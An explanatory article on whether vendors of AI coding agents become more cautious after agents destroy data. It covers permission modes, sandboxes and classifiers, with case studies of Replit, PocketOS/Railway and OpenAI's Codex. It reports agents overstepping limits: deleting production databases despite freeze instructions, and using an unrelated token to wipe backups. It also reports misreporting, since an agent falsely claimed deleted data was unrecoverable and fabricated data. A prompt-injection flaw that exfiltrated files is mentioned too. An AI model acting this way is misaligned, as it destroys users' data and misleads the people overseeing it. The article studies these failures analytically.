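# Do costly failures make the vendors of AI agents more cautious?

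## Why agents act without asking, and what caution would mean

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or calling online services, whereas a chatbot only returns text. Coding agents, which write and run software, are the most established kind. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its own agent, Claude Code, spent an average of 20 hours a week with it.

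Vendors (the companies that sell or distribute agents, or the models and infrastructure behind them) compete partly on how long an agent can work unattended. Some agents have destroyed data or disrupted live services while working this way. Whether such failures make vendors more cautious depends on what counts as caution, which depends on how agents work.

### How a coding agent works

A coding agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a surrounding program, which can act on a computer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the output to the text so far, and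 sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without requesting another tool, which can take hundreds of rounds for a single user instruction.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives the example of a user telling the agent to "fix the failing tests". The agent might run the tests, read the error messages, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. Three of these steps only involve reading, two run code, and one changes files. The agent has the user's own access throughout, so it can run any command the user could type. If a developer's machine holds a password to the company's live database, the agent can probably use that too.

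A mistaken command is most likely to do lasting harm in a database. Developers use a development database for building and testing, while a production database holds the live data of a running service, such as its customers' accounts and orders. Replit, which hosts the apps its agent builds from a description, gives every app one of each. Code finds its database through a setting named DATABASE_URL, which has one value in the workspace and another in the published app, as Replit's *Development and production* explains. The same command to delete a table therefore deletes test records in the workspace but real customers' records in the published app, and nothing in the command shows which it will delete. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's production database, an incident recorded in *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, a survey by the security vendor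 Adversa AI. Replit's agent can now edit the development database but not the production one.

### Prompts, modes and sandboxes

The surrounding program can pause between the model's request and the action. An approval prompt is a request that the user allow a specific action before the agent takes it. An auto-approve mode is a setting that lets the agent act with few or no such prompts.

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the modes Claude Code offers. In Manual mode, the program stops to ask the user before most file edits, shell commands and network connections. "Accept edits" lets the agent change files in the project folder and run common file commands there, including deletion, but other commands still bring up a prompt. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user and blocks the ones it rates as risky. "Bypass permissions" mode removes nearly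 every check.

With a sandbox, the operating system instead limits what the agent's commands can access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) divides the sandbox into two parts, one limiting which folders the agent can change and the other limiting which servers it can contact. Both are needed, because an agent tricked by an attacker could send out the user's secret keys without the network limit, and could change files to escape the sandbox without the folder limit.

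According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, the sandbox sets the technical boundary, and the approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask before crossing it. Under the usual settings, Codex edits files and runs routine commands inside the project folder without asking, but asks before going beyond that boundary. The "Full access" setting removes both the boundary and the approval prompts.

A default is the setting a user gets without choosing one. By default, Codex runs in a sandbox and asks the user before acting outside it. Claude Code's default was Manual mode until August 2026, when auto mode replaced it on most plans.

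### What a question costs

If a developer starts a large job at six in the evening and goes home, an agent that stops for approval at ten past six will have done only ten minutes of work by morning, while a rival that kept going may have finished. When Anthropic introduced an alternative to its own conservative default in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it gave the default's drawback as users being unable to start a big task and walk away.

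*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no permission. Under manual approval, each of the other 720 would have had to wait for a person. A second agent reviewed them instead, approving 713 and refusing 7. Codex found a safer route in 4 of the 7 refused cases, which left 3 stops for the user. If each stop took one minute, the stops would add up to twelve hours under manual approval and three minutes under automatic review. The true ratio depends on the task and on how tightly the user restricts the sandbox, but the gap is large enough that a buyer comparing two products would notice it within a day.

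Vendors use that difference to sell their agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that team and enterprise users who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (packages of code changes submitted for review) than those who didn't. Some of the gap may come from differences between the people who adopt the mode and those who don't.

Users also turn off permission prompts themselves. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had given it standing permission to run any command beginning with the word "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might want to do. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users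 let about 20% of sessions run on full auto-approval, and experienced users do so about twice as often. So even if a vendor keeps its prompts, its agent may ask for permission less often than the settings page suggests.

### Four forms of caution

A vendor that wants a safer agent can make it ask before acting, restrict what it may do, limit what it can reach, or make its actions reversible. A product can be strong in one of these and weak in the rest.

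When an agent asks before acting, a person can judge the action first. This check is less useful when the person lacks expertise or has approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows when prompts pile up. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that prompts were a workable first defense for Claude Code because its typical user can read a shell command. Anthropic did not expect users of Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, to judge such commands, and instead put the agent in a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own files).

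Restriction uses a rule, rather than a person, to determine which actions may proceed. The rule can be a fixed list, as when a Codex user forbids all commands that start with certain words, or a model's judgment, as with the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of work in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched a pattern and issued a deletion. Anthropic designed the classifier to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. But a model's judgment can be wrong, and an action that gets past a rule takes full effect. In March 2026, the classifier let through 17% of a small set of 52 overreaching actions from real sessions.

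Containment means technical limits on what an agent can reach. Unlike a rule against deleting a production table, these limits hold whatever the agent decides. Replit's agent, for most apps, looks at live data through a read-only copy, so it can't delete the original by mistake. Containment can fail through the connections it leaves open. Anthropic describes a flaw in Cowork, disclosed by an outside party, in which hidden instructions in a file led the agent to upload the user's other files to an attacker's account. The sandbox allowed the traffic because it was going to Anthropic's own servers, which the product needs to function. Containment may also cover only some of the tools an agent uses. Codex's sandbox applies to the commands Codex runs itself, and Bolin notes that tools from outside providers have to supply their own safeguards.

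Making an agent's actions reversible limits how long the damage from a bad action lasts, though it does not prevent the action. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. Anthropic states that this covers only files, and that changes to databases, online services and deployed software cannot be undone this way. Replit's support staff can restore a removed production database for seven days, after which Replit deletes it permanently.

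Vendors often replace one form of caution, asking for permission, with another, containment. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code, permission prompts fell by 84%. The company counts this as a benefit because it holds that tight limits on what an agent can access allow looser oversight. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, made the same trade. Its *Agent Sandboxing* presents a sandbox without network access as the way to let commands run automatically, though users can still choose "Ask Every Time".

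Vendors can also loosen containment by giving agents more access. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine there. The company says better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but it acknowledges that the damage a single failure could do keeps growing. Counts of permission prompts or blocked commands would not show this change.

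Calling a vendor "more cautious" tells a buyer little unless it is clear what form the caution takes, as a case in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026) illustrates. The case is an anonymized anecdote from three employees of Bluebear, a security company, who don't claim it is typical. Three developers on one team had turned off approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down, and their machines held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables in production. No production data was lost, because both were temporary tables that the developers had recently made and planned to rebuild, but nothing in the setup would have distinguished a temporary table from a vital one before the command ran. Turning every prompt back on would have brought back the interruptions. Salomon and colleagues mostly propose containment: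 read-only access to production by default, temporary permission when a task needs more, and an extra authorization step only for commands that alter production tables.

### Four tests for a return to caution

After a publicized failure, a vendor usually has some new safeguard to point to. Four questions help to establish how much it amounts to.

A vendor may have planned a change before the incident it follows, so timing alone is poor evidence that the incident caused the change. Anthropic announced the Claude Code sandbox in October 2025. On 21 October, after the announcement, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted every user-owned file on a Linux system, a case that Adversa AI includes in its survey. Someone who knew only the month of each event could mistake the sandbox for a response to the deletion. Better evidence would be a test version or published plan that predates the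 incident, or an explanation from the vendor specific enough to check.

One sign of a vendor's caution is whether a safeguard is on by default, since an optional one protects only the users who know about it. Adversa AI recounts how a Cursor user lost the contents of a computer in June 2025 while running the agent without approval prompts. Other users then pointed out on the company's forum that Cursor had settings to protect against file deletion, but they were off by default. A default shows what the vendor chose for people who never open the settings page, though not how many users later override it.

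A new default may not change existing users' settings. When Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026, it switched only people who had never picked a mode. Those who had picked one might be asked once whether to change, and nothing changed where a team's administrator had fixed the mode. A stricter default introduced on the same terms would not switch the most exposed users, those who had already turned prompts off. Vendors can also override existing settings. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends a user's older permissions if they are broad enough to allow arbitrary code, and restores them when the user leaves the mode.

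Claude Code launched with prompts for file changes, commands and network access. In March 2026 users could switch on auto mode. In August it became the default for individual and team plans, and later versions made it the default for every plan. Anthropic has also made a smaller change in the other direction. Since a recent version, automated runs with no person at the keyboard start in Manual mode, and actions that need approval fail unless someone has arranged for approval. Anthropic notes that some of these runs could previously start in auto mode.

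### Two opposed positions

One position holds that the market will correct vendors whose agents do damage. A lost database is hard to miss and expensive to repair, and the customer knows whose agent deleted it. Customers who have suffered such a loss, or read about one, can leave, pay less or stay away. Economists call this pressure market discipline. These customers want calibrated asking, in which an agent asks a question if the expected harm it would prevent outweighs the burden of the interruption, and otherwise proceeds. An agent that asks about everything is too slow for them. The vendor whose agent comes closest to calibrated asking wins customers from rivals whose agents ask too often or too seldom, so on this view costly failures lead vendors to build agents that are better at judging when to be cautious.

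The opposing position holds that competition discourages caution because buyers notice an agent's speed on the first day but may never see whether it is safe against a rare disaster. An agent that has deleted nothing in six months could be well protected or merely lucky. Its safety is therefore a credence good, a quality that buyers cannot judge even after using the product. When a vendor spends engineering time on safeguards, or slows its agent down for their sake, its customers can't tell whether the time is well spent or wasted. Rivals that cut the safeguards gain users, and the careful vendor has to follow or lose customers. This race to the bottom leaves all the vendors with less protection than they would jointly prefer, and an incident interrupts it only for as long as people remember.

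## Replit before and after the deleted database

Replit sells its agent to developers and to people who can't program. Users can build an app by describing it in conversation, which is known as vibe coding. The company runs the agent and the computers and databases it works on, so it can change any of these after a failure. Replit publishes dated release notes, which make its response to the July 2025 database deletion fairly easy to trace.

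### One database for everything

Until the summer of 2025, a Replit app normally had a single database, which the agent changed while building the app and the published app used to store its customers' data. Plushcap's *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit*, a summary of an engineering post by Joe Thom, notes that sharing one database made changes simpler. If the agent added a column for phone numbers, the live app had it too, without anyone repeating the change, but mistakes also reached the live data.

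By January 2025, months before the deletion, users on Replit's forum were asking for separate databases. One had already opened a free database with an outside company, Neon, and given the agent the database's address. In another thread, *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD*, a user wrote that an untested change could destroy a live database and asked Replit to handle the separation automatically. Another user in the thread, whom Replit's support staff had told to create a second, blank project and copy the code across, warned that the agent would falsely say one project could hold two separate databases.

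Replit was working on a fix before the deletion. In the forum thread *Best Practice for Managing Dev and Production Environments in a Live Game*, the owner of an online basketball game described "walking on eggshells" with every update. Someone replied that the owner should contact Vic Kim of Replit, who was "currently testing" a split between development and production databases, and linked to a post by Kim on X. The reply is undated, but X encodes the time of posting in each post's identification number, which dates Kim's post to 2 July 2025 at 19:12 UTC, 16 days before the agent deleted the database.

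The incident probably brought the release forward, but it didn't give Replit the idea. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, wrote in a statement carried by The Stack that the company had worked "around the weekend" to start rolling out the separation. The deletion happened on a Friday, and a company starting from nothing could hardly have had a new database system ready by Monday. Without a planned release date to compare with, it is hard to say whether the release came a few days early or several months early.

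### The deletion

The customer was Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run online software businesses. In July 2025 Lemkin spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with Replit's agent, and posted about it daily on X. The early posts were admiring. Lemkin predicted spending $8,000 a month on the service, according to dev.ua's *The “safest” vibecoding tool Replit ignored user instructions and deleted its database*, which relays reporting by The Register. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that by 17 July Lemkin was complaining that the agent had been deceptive all day.

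Lemkin had put the project under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Replit's system couldn't enforce the freeze by refusing changes, according to the account SaaStr published afterwards. The freeze consisted of instructions that Lemkin typed to the agent, including eleven warnings in capital letters. One instruction, quoted by Tom's Hardware, was "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". Nothing in the program around the model blocked commands that contradicted these instructions.

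On 18 July the agent deleted the database, removing records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to SaaStr, the agent ran destructive commands on the live data after some of its database queries came back empty.

Many of these details come from the agent's own replies. Tom's Hardware attributes the record counts to the agent's answer when Lemkin asked what it had done, and the often-repeated explanation that it had "panicked" also came from the agent. A language model asked to explain an error will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the cause, and SFist (2025) reported that this agent had already made up reports and user data. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not post the exact prompts or the whole sequence of events. Masad confirmed the deletion itself, and Fortune quotes his post, in which he called it "unacceptable" that an agent working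 in development had deleted production data.

The agent then told Lemkin that the data was gone for good. But Replit already had a rollback function, described in its quick-start guide, that returns a project and its database to an earlier checkpoint. SaaStr attributes the false statement partly to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. Lemkin believed the agent at first but later recovered the data, according to Fortune, though a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. Lemkin told Fortune that the lesson was to challenge the agent's statements about what it had destroyed.

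A rollback can be damaging for an app in daily use because it discards everything after the checkpoint. If an online shop used the same database for development and live data, restoring yesterday's checkpoint would erase today's orders.

It is less clear whether Lemkin's app was in real use. The Stack called "production" a grand term for what it regarded as a pet project, quickly built to test Replit. SaaStr describes the contents as live business data, but also calls the app one "we were working to build". Lemkin got the records back, and no report describes customers who lost a service, so the lasting damage was small, even though the same fault could have hit any Replit app with paying customers. The failure stood out for the size of its audience. California Insider put the views of Lemkin's post at almost 2.5 million. Replit was responding to a serious weakness that many people had just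 read about, and the case does not show how it would have responded to a larger loss that nobody posted about.

### What Replit changed

According to SaaStr, Masad announced within 72 hours that Replit would add separate databases, better restoration, access to documentation for the agent, and a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. These features appeared over the following seven weeks.

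The database split came first and was in beta by 24 July, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. On 1 August, Replit gave the agent access to its documentation and redesigned the database screen so that the development and production databases were easier to tell apart, according to the release notes in *August 1, 2025*. An agent that can look up the rollback function is less likely to deny that the function exists, but it can still be wrong about what it has done.

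Replit released Plan mode on 5 September. Masad had presented it in July as an answer to users' frustration over code freezes, a way to discuss a project "without risking your codebase". According to Replit's release notes, users could also draw up a list of tasks in Plan mode and then have the agent carry out "long-running tasks" in build mode, so the feature also prepared the agent for longer unattended work. Before the release, SaaStr had doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze, since it protects a project only while the user stays in it.

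The split between development and production databases has since become an established part of the product, and the agent can change only the development database. According to Replit's documentation, when the user publishes the app, the publishing screen flags changes that could remove data and offers a test of the app on a copy of the production database with the changes already made. Replit changes the real database only if the user approves. A conventional program called drizzle-kit, rather than the language model, applies the changes in structure.

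If the development and live databases had been separate on 18 July, the same commands would have emptied the development database and left the live records intact. This protection would not have depended on the agent understanding the freeze or on Lemkin's eleven warnings.

Under this arrangement, Replit also asks the user a question at the point where a mistake would do the most harm, instead of at every step. The user still has to understand the question. If the agent has renamed a column from "phone" to "mobile", for example, the user must confirm that this is a rename, or Replit drops the data in the old column. A developer will probably see why that matters, but someone who has built an app entirely through conversation may not. A forum user in *Change Management on Deployed Apps* criticized Replit for handing out the new databases with no real explanation of why or how to use them.

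The split protects only the production database that Replit manages. An app can instead use another company's database, with the connection details stored among the project's secrets, which the agent can read. A customer who followed the forum's earlier advice and gave the agent the address of an outside database may therefore still be giving it access to live data.

Inconvenience can lead users to reconnect the two databases. After the release, a user in *Manage DEV STAGING AND PROD* praised the separation but complained that testing was difficult because the development database stayed empty while the real data piled up in production. Another user advised having the agent write a script that connects to the production database and downloads its contents. Such a script only needs to read the live data, but it needs a working connection to do so, and a mistake in the script could change or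 delete that data.

### Who got the protection, and when

On Replit's current infrastructure, publishing an app automatically creates a production database if the development database contains anything. This default is a strong safeguard because it works even for new customers who don't know the danger exists.

The beta covered new apps first, and Replit later extended it to everyone, according to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, which summarizes the launch post. SaaStr reported a promise that Replit would move existing apps over without any effort by their owners. But according to Replit's documentation, some owners have to turn on an option when publishing to get a separate production database. This applies to apps still on the older system, used until December 2025, in which Replit kept development databases with Neon.

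Copied apps stayed exposed the longest. Under the older system, copying an app also copied the address of its database, so the original, the copy and the published versions of both shared one database. Someone experimenting with a copy could damage the original's live data. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after the deletion of Lemkin's database. Its documentation includes instructions for owners whose published apps stopped working as a result. This suggests why a vendor might hesitate to force a safer arrangement on existing customers, since the change can itself cause an outage.

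The delay matters in judging Replit's response. A customer who read in late July that Replit had separated its databases could reasonably have thought their own app was safe, but for some apps this wasn't true until the following summer.

### Longer runs and fewer stops

On 10 September 2025, less than eight weeks after the deletion, Replit released Agent 3. According to Replit's release notes, it could work for up to 200 minutes at a stretch, testing the app in a real browser and fixing the faults it found. Masad called it "10× more autonomous" and compared it to the arrival of full self-driving in an announcement reproduced by TestingCatalog. The tenfold figure refers to running time, as the previous version could work for about 20 minutes, according to Marketing AI Institute. A teaser quoted in the forum thread *Replit 3 latest teaser video* promised an agent that removed "the need for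 manual oversight".

In July, Lemkin complained that Replit's agent had acted without permission. In September, Replit advertised a new agent by how long it could run without a person. Running time is only a rough guide to how often an agent asks for approval, since the older version may have stopped because it was stuck. But Replit was clearly selling less supervision, and it had separated development databases from live ones to limit what unsupervised work could do to a customer's live data.

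On 19 September, Replit began letting users choose how much independence to give the agent. Its *September 19, 2025* lists four autonomy levels. At Low, the agent only carries out a list of tasks. Medium adds a review of the code, High a review of the whole app, and Max lets the agent plan by itself. These levels govern how much work the agent takes on. They don't work like Claude Code's Manual mode, and Replit doesn't say in its description of Low that the agent will ask before it deletes something.

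In the forum thread *Replit is listening*, a user complained about setting the agent to medium autonomy and letting it work for five minutes. It removed three components of the app, built a redirect that the app didn't need and made existing faults worse, for a charge of $2.11. The user then rolled the project back to its state before the conversation. This is a single angry post about a new release, so it can't show how often such things happened. The agent still did damage without asking, but the damage was to code under development, and the user could undo it, losing only half an hour and the money spent.

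The complaints about Agent 3 in these threads are mostly about money. One user responded to the teaser by saying they wouldn't let an agent run that long until someone had proved it wouldn't empty their bank account. Replit charges for the agent's work, so users who leave it running have reason to worry about the bill. The pricing also gives Replit a reason to favor long runs, whatever it believes about their safety.

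In the same few months that Replit cut off the agent's access to its customers' most valuable data, it gave the agent new access to other data. Agent 3 could connect to outside services such as Slack, Notion, Dropbox and Google Drive, and build automations that used them. Limits on what the agent can do to a database don't protect files that a customer keeps in Dropbox.

A year later Replit was still pursuing both more automation and stronger safeguards. In October 2026 critical flaws were found in software that much of the internet depends on, and Replit said that its existing isolation had kept attackers from exploiting the flaws in the operating system. In *Replit's Architecture Behind Secure Agent Work*, Chávez (2026) wrote, "Security must scale with autonomy," and proposed automating more of the company's response to security threats, with people setting the policies and deciding where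 approval is necessary. In November the company described a new sandbox built from microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own operating-system kernel, which makes it harder for a fault or an attack in one project to spread to others. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) lists stronger isolation as one of the sandbox's purposes, alongside faster startup and more storage.

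This later work is hard to attribute to the 2025 deletion, because isolating projects from one another protects customers against attackers and each other. It doesn't stop a customer's own agent from deleting that customer's data, as happened to Lemkin.

Also in November, Replit (2026) launched Missions, in which a swarm of agents pursues a goal within a budget and boundaries that the customer sets. The company's example is a monitoring system that a swarm built for Replit itself in two days on a $3,000 budget. Missions asks customers at the beginning what they want. A company that sets the goal of winning ten business customers, for instance, must say whether a paid trial counts as a win. These answers help the agents avoid misdirected work, but they can't cover a risky action that only comes up later. For that, the customer depends on the boundaries.

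Over sixteen months, Replit's agents began working for much longer without a person but lost the ability to alter the production databases that Replit manages. After its best-known failure, Replit therefore became less cautious if caution means having agents ask a person, but more cautious about how much a mistake can destroy, and it has so far kept that limit.

### The commercial outcome

Lemkin stopped using Replit for a few days at most. California Insider reported that Lemkin announced a return to the service on 22 July, four days after the deletion, and SFist quoted Lemkin's praise for its "mega improvements". But Lemkin told Fortune that while Replit's changes were important steps, apps built this way were "not quite there" for many commercial uses.

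Lemkin and Replit then grew closer. According to SaaStr, he gave a talk at Replit about 125 days of vibe coding, which had produced more than ten apps that people had used over 750,000 times. Replit also published a customer story about him, *Jason Lemkin Transforms SaaStr with Replit*, which reports seven apps in production within three months.

Lemkin probably gave Replit a second chance partly because it fixed the fault, but he was an unusual customer. The chief executive answered his complaint in public within days, Lemkin got his data back, and the experiment gave him material for his audience. A customer with no following who lost a database would have had less of Replit's attention and less reason to try the product again.

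Investors were not put off either. On the day Agent 3 came out, Replit (2025) announced that it had raised $250 million at a valuation of $3 billion, almost three times its 2023 valuation. Its annualized revenue, meaning current revenue projected over a full year, had grown from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year. Much of that growth must have come before July, so it is weak evidence of how customers reacted to the news. The funding is similarly weak evidence of how investors reacted, because the talks had begun before the announcement. Bloomberg Law's *AI Coding Startup Replit Valued at $3 Billion With New Funding* (2025) notes that Bloomberg had already reported on them.

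Later figures are better evidence. Sacra's *Replit* estimates annualized revenue of $300 million at the end of 2025 and $525 million in April 2026. If these estimates are about right, revenue doubled in the four months after the September announcement and kept rising fast. Founded reports that Replit's valuation reached $9 billion in 2026 and that the company was aiming for $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of the year. If Replit lost customers because of the deletion, it lost too few to stop the company growing.

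According to Sramana Mitra, Masad says that very few customers leave and that net retention is as high as 300%. Net retention is what a group of customers spends now as a percentage of what the same group spent a year earlier, so 300% means that their spending has tripled. It can be high even when customers leave, because one customer who spends ten times as much makes up for several who have gone. It also leaves out people who read about the deletion and never signed up.

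Replit might have grown this much without the fix. Demand for vibe coding was rising across the industry, and Founded puts the annual revenue of Lovable, a rival, at $400 million. Testing whether the database split won customers back would require comparing Replit with a similar vendor that suffered a similar deletion and changed nothing.

Replit had a business reason to split the databases even without the incident. The models in Lemkin's project were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which rivals could also use. In January 2025 Semafor asked Masad whether relying on models available to rivals left Replit without much of a moat, meaning an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. Masad pointed to the platform around the model, which runs the code, manages the databases and puts apps online, but called it a head start and "not a durable moat". To keep that lead, Replit had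 to keep improving the platform, and business customers expect separate databases. One forum user waiting for the split had welcomed it for making Replit "more enterprise grade".

The split was also an unusually easy precaution for Replit. A version was already in testing, the company controlled the databases, and the change did not slow the agent. An enforced code freeze, or a prompt before each destructive command, would have reduced the independence that Replit was about to advertise. The company instead released Plan mode and let users decide when to turn it on. Its response is therefore weak evidence of what a vendor does when the only available safeguard slows the agent, or when the data at risk is on a customer's own computer, where the vendor can't move it out of reach.

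## What other vendors changed after their agents destroyed data

Replit controlled both the agent and the database that the agent deleted, so one company could find and fix the weakness. Most coding agents work on computers and services that the agent's vendor doesn't own. The model, the program around it and the database may come from three different companies, and each can fix only its own part.

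Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, 49 were demonstrated attacks, and 83 described a weakness without showing any harm. Across the 207 incidents and attacks, the agent deleted something in 39% of cases, did damage by writing to files in 44%, and leaked secrets in 17%. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were beyond full recovery, 29% took substantial work to fix, and 31% were easy to undo. These recovery figures cover all three kinds of harm, not only deletions.

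### A delay before deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 it was using Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment, a copy of the service for testing changes. The hosting company Railway stored PocketOS's data.

The founder, Crane, recounts what happened next in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, the unit of storage that holds a database at Railway. It found an access token, a kind of password for programs, in a file unrelated to the task, and used it to send Railway a single request. Nine seconds later, the production database and Railway's backups of it were gone. The newest copy that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next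 morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails.

The PocketOS deletion happened on Friday 24 April. Crane's post dates it to a Friday afternoon, one day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, and the AI Incident Database also gives 24 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists the case under 27 April.

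Railway already had a safeguard against this kind of loss, but it covered only volumes deleted on the company's website. Abdelwahab gives the company's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway kept the data from those volumes for 48 hours in case the customer changed their mind. When a program deleted a volume through Railway's API, the channel that software uses to control the service, the deletion took effect at once. Immediate deletion had suited scripts that people write in advance and run repeatedly. An agent makes up its instructions as it goes, so a request from a program no longer implies that a person has thought about it.

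Within days, Railway applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and delayed the removal of backups as well. It also recovered PocketOS's data. If the delay had covered API deletions on 24 April, Crane would have had two days to cancel the agent's request. The delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell.

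Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, and complained that every Railway token gave full control of the account. According to Abdelwahab, Railway did offer tokens limited to one project or one environment, but its token-creation screen made the broadest kind the easiest to create. A token limited to staging would have kept the agent away from the production volume. Railway promised to review how it presents the choice. In the Railway forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, sungkhum asked what would change. Other users also wanted narrower tokens, but the reply on Railway's behalf mentioned only the two-day delay.

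Railway has kept the 48-hour delay as the default instead of letting programs delete volumes immediately again, even though the delay inconveniences some customers. In about August 2026, meirelon complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that deleted volumes were still there, and learned that they would remain until the 48 hours had passed. Another customer, in *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, couldn't reinstall a program because the old volume still counted toward the storage limit.

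### What Cursor and Anthropic contributed

Crane blamed Cursor as well as Railway, because Cursor had advertised guardrails in its documentation against commands that could destroy production environments. PocketOS had also written safety rules into its project settings. When asked to explain itself, the agent listed rules it had broken. As with the reply from Replit's agent, this list is poor evidence of why the deletion happened. But Crane says the rules it quoted match Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own, so the model had probably received them. One rule forbade irreversible commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, that rule didn't cover a hosting company's storage.

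A sandbox without network access would have stopped the request from reaching Railway. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found that Cursor and Codex had a sandbox on by default, though both offered to rerun a command outside it if the command failed inside. Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot had an optional sandbox, and OpenCode had none. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor's sandbox was on that Friday.

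Railway publicly explained its part in the deletion, but by the end of that week Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about theirs (*Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). Either company may have changed something later without mentioning PocketOS. Anthropic's classifier for risky actions, available since March, is part of Claude Code and doesn't protect someone who uses a Claude model inside Cursor. To protect those users, Anthropic would have to change the model itself, and outsiders would struggle to connect a change in training with one deleted database.

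### New rules for Codex

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July 2026. Within days, the investor Matt Shumer reported that the flagship version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted almost every file on a Mac, and the developer Bruno Lemos reported losing a production database, according to *Пользователи GPT-5.6 столкнулись с удалением личных файлов и баз данных* (Antipov, 2026). Both had given Codex full access, the setting without a sandbox or approval prompts. By 12 July, the OECD's public incident monitor had listed the deletions under the title *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026).

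Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* relays an explanation from Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. The model tried to point HOME, the setting that stores the location of a user's personal folder, at a temporary folder, but it made a mistake and deleted the personal folder instead. This fits Shumer's loss but doesn't obviously explain how Lemos lost a database, which *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) attributes to "destructive integration tests" that the agent ran without being asked.

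Sottiaux pointed out that these users had turned off OpenAI's protections, but also wrote, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*, that OpenAI did not want Codex to behave this way even with full access. The company promised to revise the instructions that Codex gives the model, steer more users toward safer settings, and add safeguards to the program that runs the model.

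One of those safeguards seems to have arrived on 16 July. Codex already refused certain destructive commands, and according to Vaughan, version 0.144.5 extended the check to more forms of forced deletion and gave clearer reasons for each refusal. The change fits Sottiaux's announcement, so it was probably a response to the deletions. The check applies whatever approval setting the user has chosen, so it also protects people who have turned off all other protections.

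Vaughan, who blogs about Codex, considers the check a stopgap that needs a sandbox behind it. A list of forbidden commands checks how a command is worded, but the damage depends on what it does. Zhong and colleagues counted this mismatch among the causes in 52 of their 290 reports. The underlying fault apparently took longer to fix. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), a short briefing dated 20 August, reports a repair to the cleanup of temporary folders, six weeks after the model's release.

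OpenAI had evidence of the danger before any customer lost a file. In June it published a system card, a document describing a model's tests and risks. Vaughan reports that in OpenAI's internal simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions at a rate of 0.019%, about six times the 0.003% rate for GPT-5.5. In one internal incident, the agent had deleted three virtual machines in place of the ones it was supposed to delete. OpenAI may have judged the rate acceptable for a product that includes a sandbox by default, and a general rate wouldn't have revealed the mistake with the HOME setting. Still, OpenAI did not withhold full access after measuring the increase, but it did add an extra block after a week of public reports.

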